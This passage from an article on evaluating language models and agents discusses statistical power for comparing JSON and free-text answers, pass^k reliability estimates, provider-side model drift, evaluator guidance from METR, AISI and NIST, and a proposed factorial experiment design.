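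The test was also too small. If the true split is 10 to 3, a set of 13 such problems reaches 11 to 2 or better only about 39% of the time. The number of problems needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

n = (1.96 √s + 0.84 √(s − d²))² / d²

where s is the share of problems on which the two formats disagree, and d is the difference in accuracy. Here s = 13/133 = 0.098 and d = 7/133 = 0.053, which gives about 280 problems. If the true difference is half as large, it takes about 1,100.

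AIME has 30 problems a year, so 280 problems would cover more than nine years of the competition, and a model has probably seen many of the older ones in training. NAAIMES's starting split uses only 20% to 30% of the questions for evaluation, so 280 evaluation problems would require a benchmark of about 930 to 1,400. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that absolute size matters more, so shrinking the tuning set makes sense here.

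Testing more problems helps only if their difficulty suits the model. Fan also ran Opus on 500 problems from HLE, an extremely hard exam, where it scored 28.8% in free text. It solved 41 problems only in free text and 40 only in JSON, a net difference of one problem.

Some of those answers, and some of the answers to the 13 AIME problems, would probably have changed even if Opus had answered in free text both times. An experimenter can measure this by running the baseline twice and counting how many results change.

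### Eight successes in a row

An average success rate doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The agents served simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and an attempt succeeded only if the agent left the database in exactly the right state and told the customer everything necessary.

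If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k successes divided by the number of ways to choose k attempts:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task, both attempts succeed in 28 of the 45 possible pairs, so its estimated pass^2 is 62%. With eight attempts per task, the estimated pass^8 for each task is 1 if all eight succeed and 0 otherwise.

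People often calculate pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all k attempts, by raising the average success rate to the power k. This works only if attempts are independent and every task is equally hard. An agent that always solves one of two tasks and never solves the other has an average of 50% and a pass^8 of 50%. An agent with a 50% chance on each task has the same average, but its pass^8 is 0.4%.

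Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 1.9%, so the shortcut would have understated GPT-4o's reliability by more than a factor of ten.

This affects the 6.34% peak reported for the office agents. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each of 60 requests eight times, so an observed pass^8 has to be a whole number of requests out of 60. Three requests would be 5.0% and four would be 6.7%, so 6.34% cannot be an observed value. The best design, GPT-4.1 as a single function-calling agent, had a success rate of 70.8%, and the reported peak matches the eighth power of that rate (0.708⁸ is 6.3%). Other entries in the paper's appendix also match the eighth power of the success rate, and some are as low as 0.1%, although a single request out of 60 would be 1.7%.

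The peak pass^8 was therefore almost certainly calculated rather than counted. The true figure is probably higher, because some requests were surely easier than others and the researchers ran the agents at temperature 0, which makes repeated attempts more alike. If GPT-4.1 had succeeded on the same requests every time, its pass^8 could have been as high as 70%. Bogavelli and colleagues could settle this with the data they have by counting the requests that succeeded in all eight attempts.

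### When the API changes

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with Fan's detailed JSON schema in the test that varied schema size. When Fan later repeated this condition, Sonnet scored 60% and then 63%, while its scores with free text and the smaller schemas stayed stable. Fan kept the original figure and attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model.

A fall of 30 points on 100 problems is far too large to be chance. If Fan had collected only the later results, the paper would have reported that Sonnet loses about 30 points under a detailed schema, and its main conclusion, that strong models lose little accuracy when they use JSON, would have looked wrong. But Sonnet scored 88.7% under the same schema in Fan's main test, so two sets of results support the conclusion and the later runs contradict it.

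NAAIMES lists several ways a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name, such as storing the model's numbers at lower precision, introducing a software bug, or changing the context length or the template that formats the prompt. Outputs also vary at temperature 0, partly because of how providers batch requests.

Running the strategies side by side, one question at a time, protects the comparison from changes that affect all of them equally. It wouldn't have helped Fan, because only one condition changed. Repeating the whole comparison on another day would reveal a change to a single condition, and a log of the date, provider and model version would help to explain it. An experimenter who needs exactly repeatable results can run an open model on their own hardware, although NAAIMES warns that evaluators who host models themselves are especially likely to run them in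 a degraded state.

### What evaluators advise

METR (2024) recommended giving a model at least basic fine-tuning for instructions and tools, a command line, and room for chain-of-thought reasoning, but described its guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only." The AI Security Institute later turned its own practice into a checklist that calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study, and reports of both positive and negative results.

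Official guidance is now moving toward the same steps. NAAIMES builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, open for comment until March 2026. NAAIMES mostly leaves agents out of scope but says that many of its practices apply to them.

Evaluators disagree more about how much scaffolds matter than about how to compare them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared the best available scaffolds with a simple ReAct agent on SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful or the benchmark has become too easy to show a difference.

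METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no advantage for the companies' own coding agents over METR's general scaffolds at the same token budget. Across many resamplings of the results, Claude Code came out ahead of a ReAct agent in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5% of samples with GPT-5. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its result.

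The two findings are compatible, since AISI's gap was largest with 2024 models and METR tested newer ones. METR also has preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. Using one scaffold for every model may therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes AISI's approach, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would help the model solve more tasks. Reading the failed runs gives some idea, because a model that misunderstood a function description needs a different fix from one that chose the wrong growth rate.

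### A design for the revenue task

An experiment on an analytical task can vary reasoning, output form and calculation separately, with two options for each, which gives eight runs. Every run would include the revenue figures in the prompt, so that looking up data doesn't affect the result.

| Form of the output | Who calculates | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
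| Free text | The model | "West; 174" | Steps in text, then "West; 174" |
| JSON | The model | A `submit_answer` call | Steps in text, then the call |
| Free text | Python | A short program as plain text | Steps in text, then the program |
| JSON | Python | The same program inside a function call | Steps in text, then the call |

The prompts would be identical except for the sentences that set the three choices. The experiment would then compare JSON with free text in four pairs of prompts, with the same reasoning and calculator settings within each pair. The other two choices would also get four matched comparisons each.

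The separation isn't perfect, because the model can still write out some of its steps as code in the Python runs without reasoning. A reasoning model may also think before it answers, so the experimenter should turn its thinking off where possible and record how many reasoning tokens it used.

About 300 evaluation questions would be enough to detect a gap like the one Fan measured for Opus. A program could generate the figures and compute the answers, which would also keep the questions out of the models' training data. The questions should differ in what they ask, because changing only the numbers would make them near copies of each other. Some should have 3 regions and others 30, because exact calculation matters more as the work gets longer. In many, the region with the largest increase in money should not be the fastest-growing one. The tuning questions should come from templates not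 used in the evaluation.

With eight attempts per question, the design needs 300 × 8 × 8 = 19,200 replies for each model and can measure pass^8 directly. McNemar's test takes one result per question and strategy, so repeated attempts need another method. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which can estimate the difficulty of each question along with the effect of each strategy. NIST demonstrated them on 22 models and three benchmarks, and in many cases they measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

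The experimenter should also write down the main comparisons before collecting any data. If there are three, a significance threshold of about 0.017 for each keeps the overall chance of a false positive near 5%. Whether JSON hurts performance more without reasoning is a separate comparison, and detecting this difference takes about four times as many test questions as detecting an average effect of the same size.

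Tree-of-thought prompting doesn't fit into the table because it also changes how much computation the model uses. The fairest baseline for it is a vote over free-text chains of thought that uses the same amount of computation, with both methods tested at several levels of computation.
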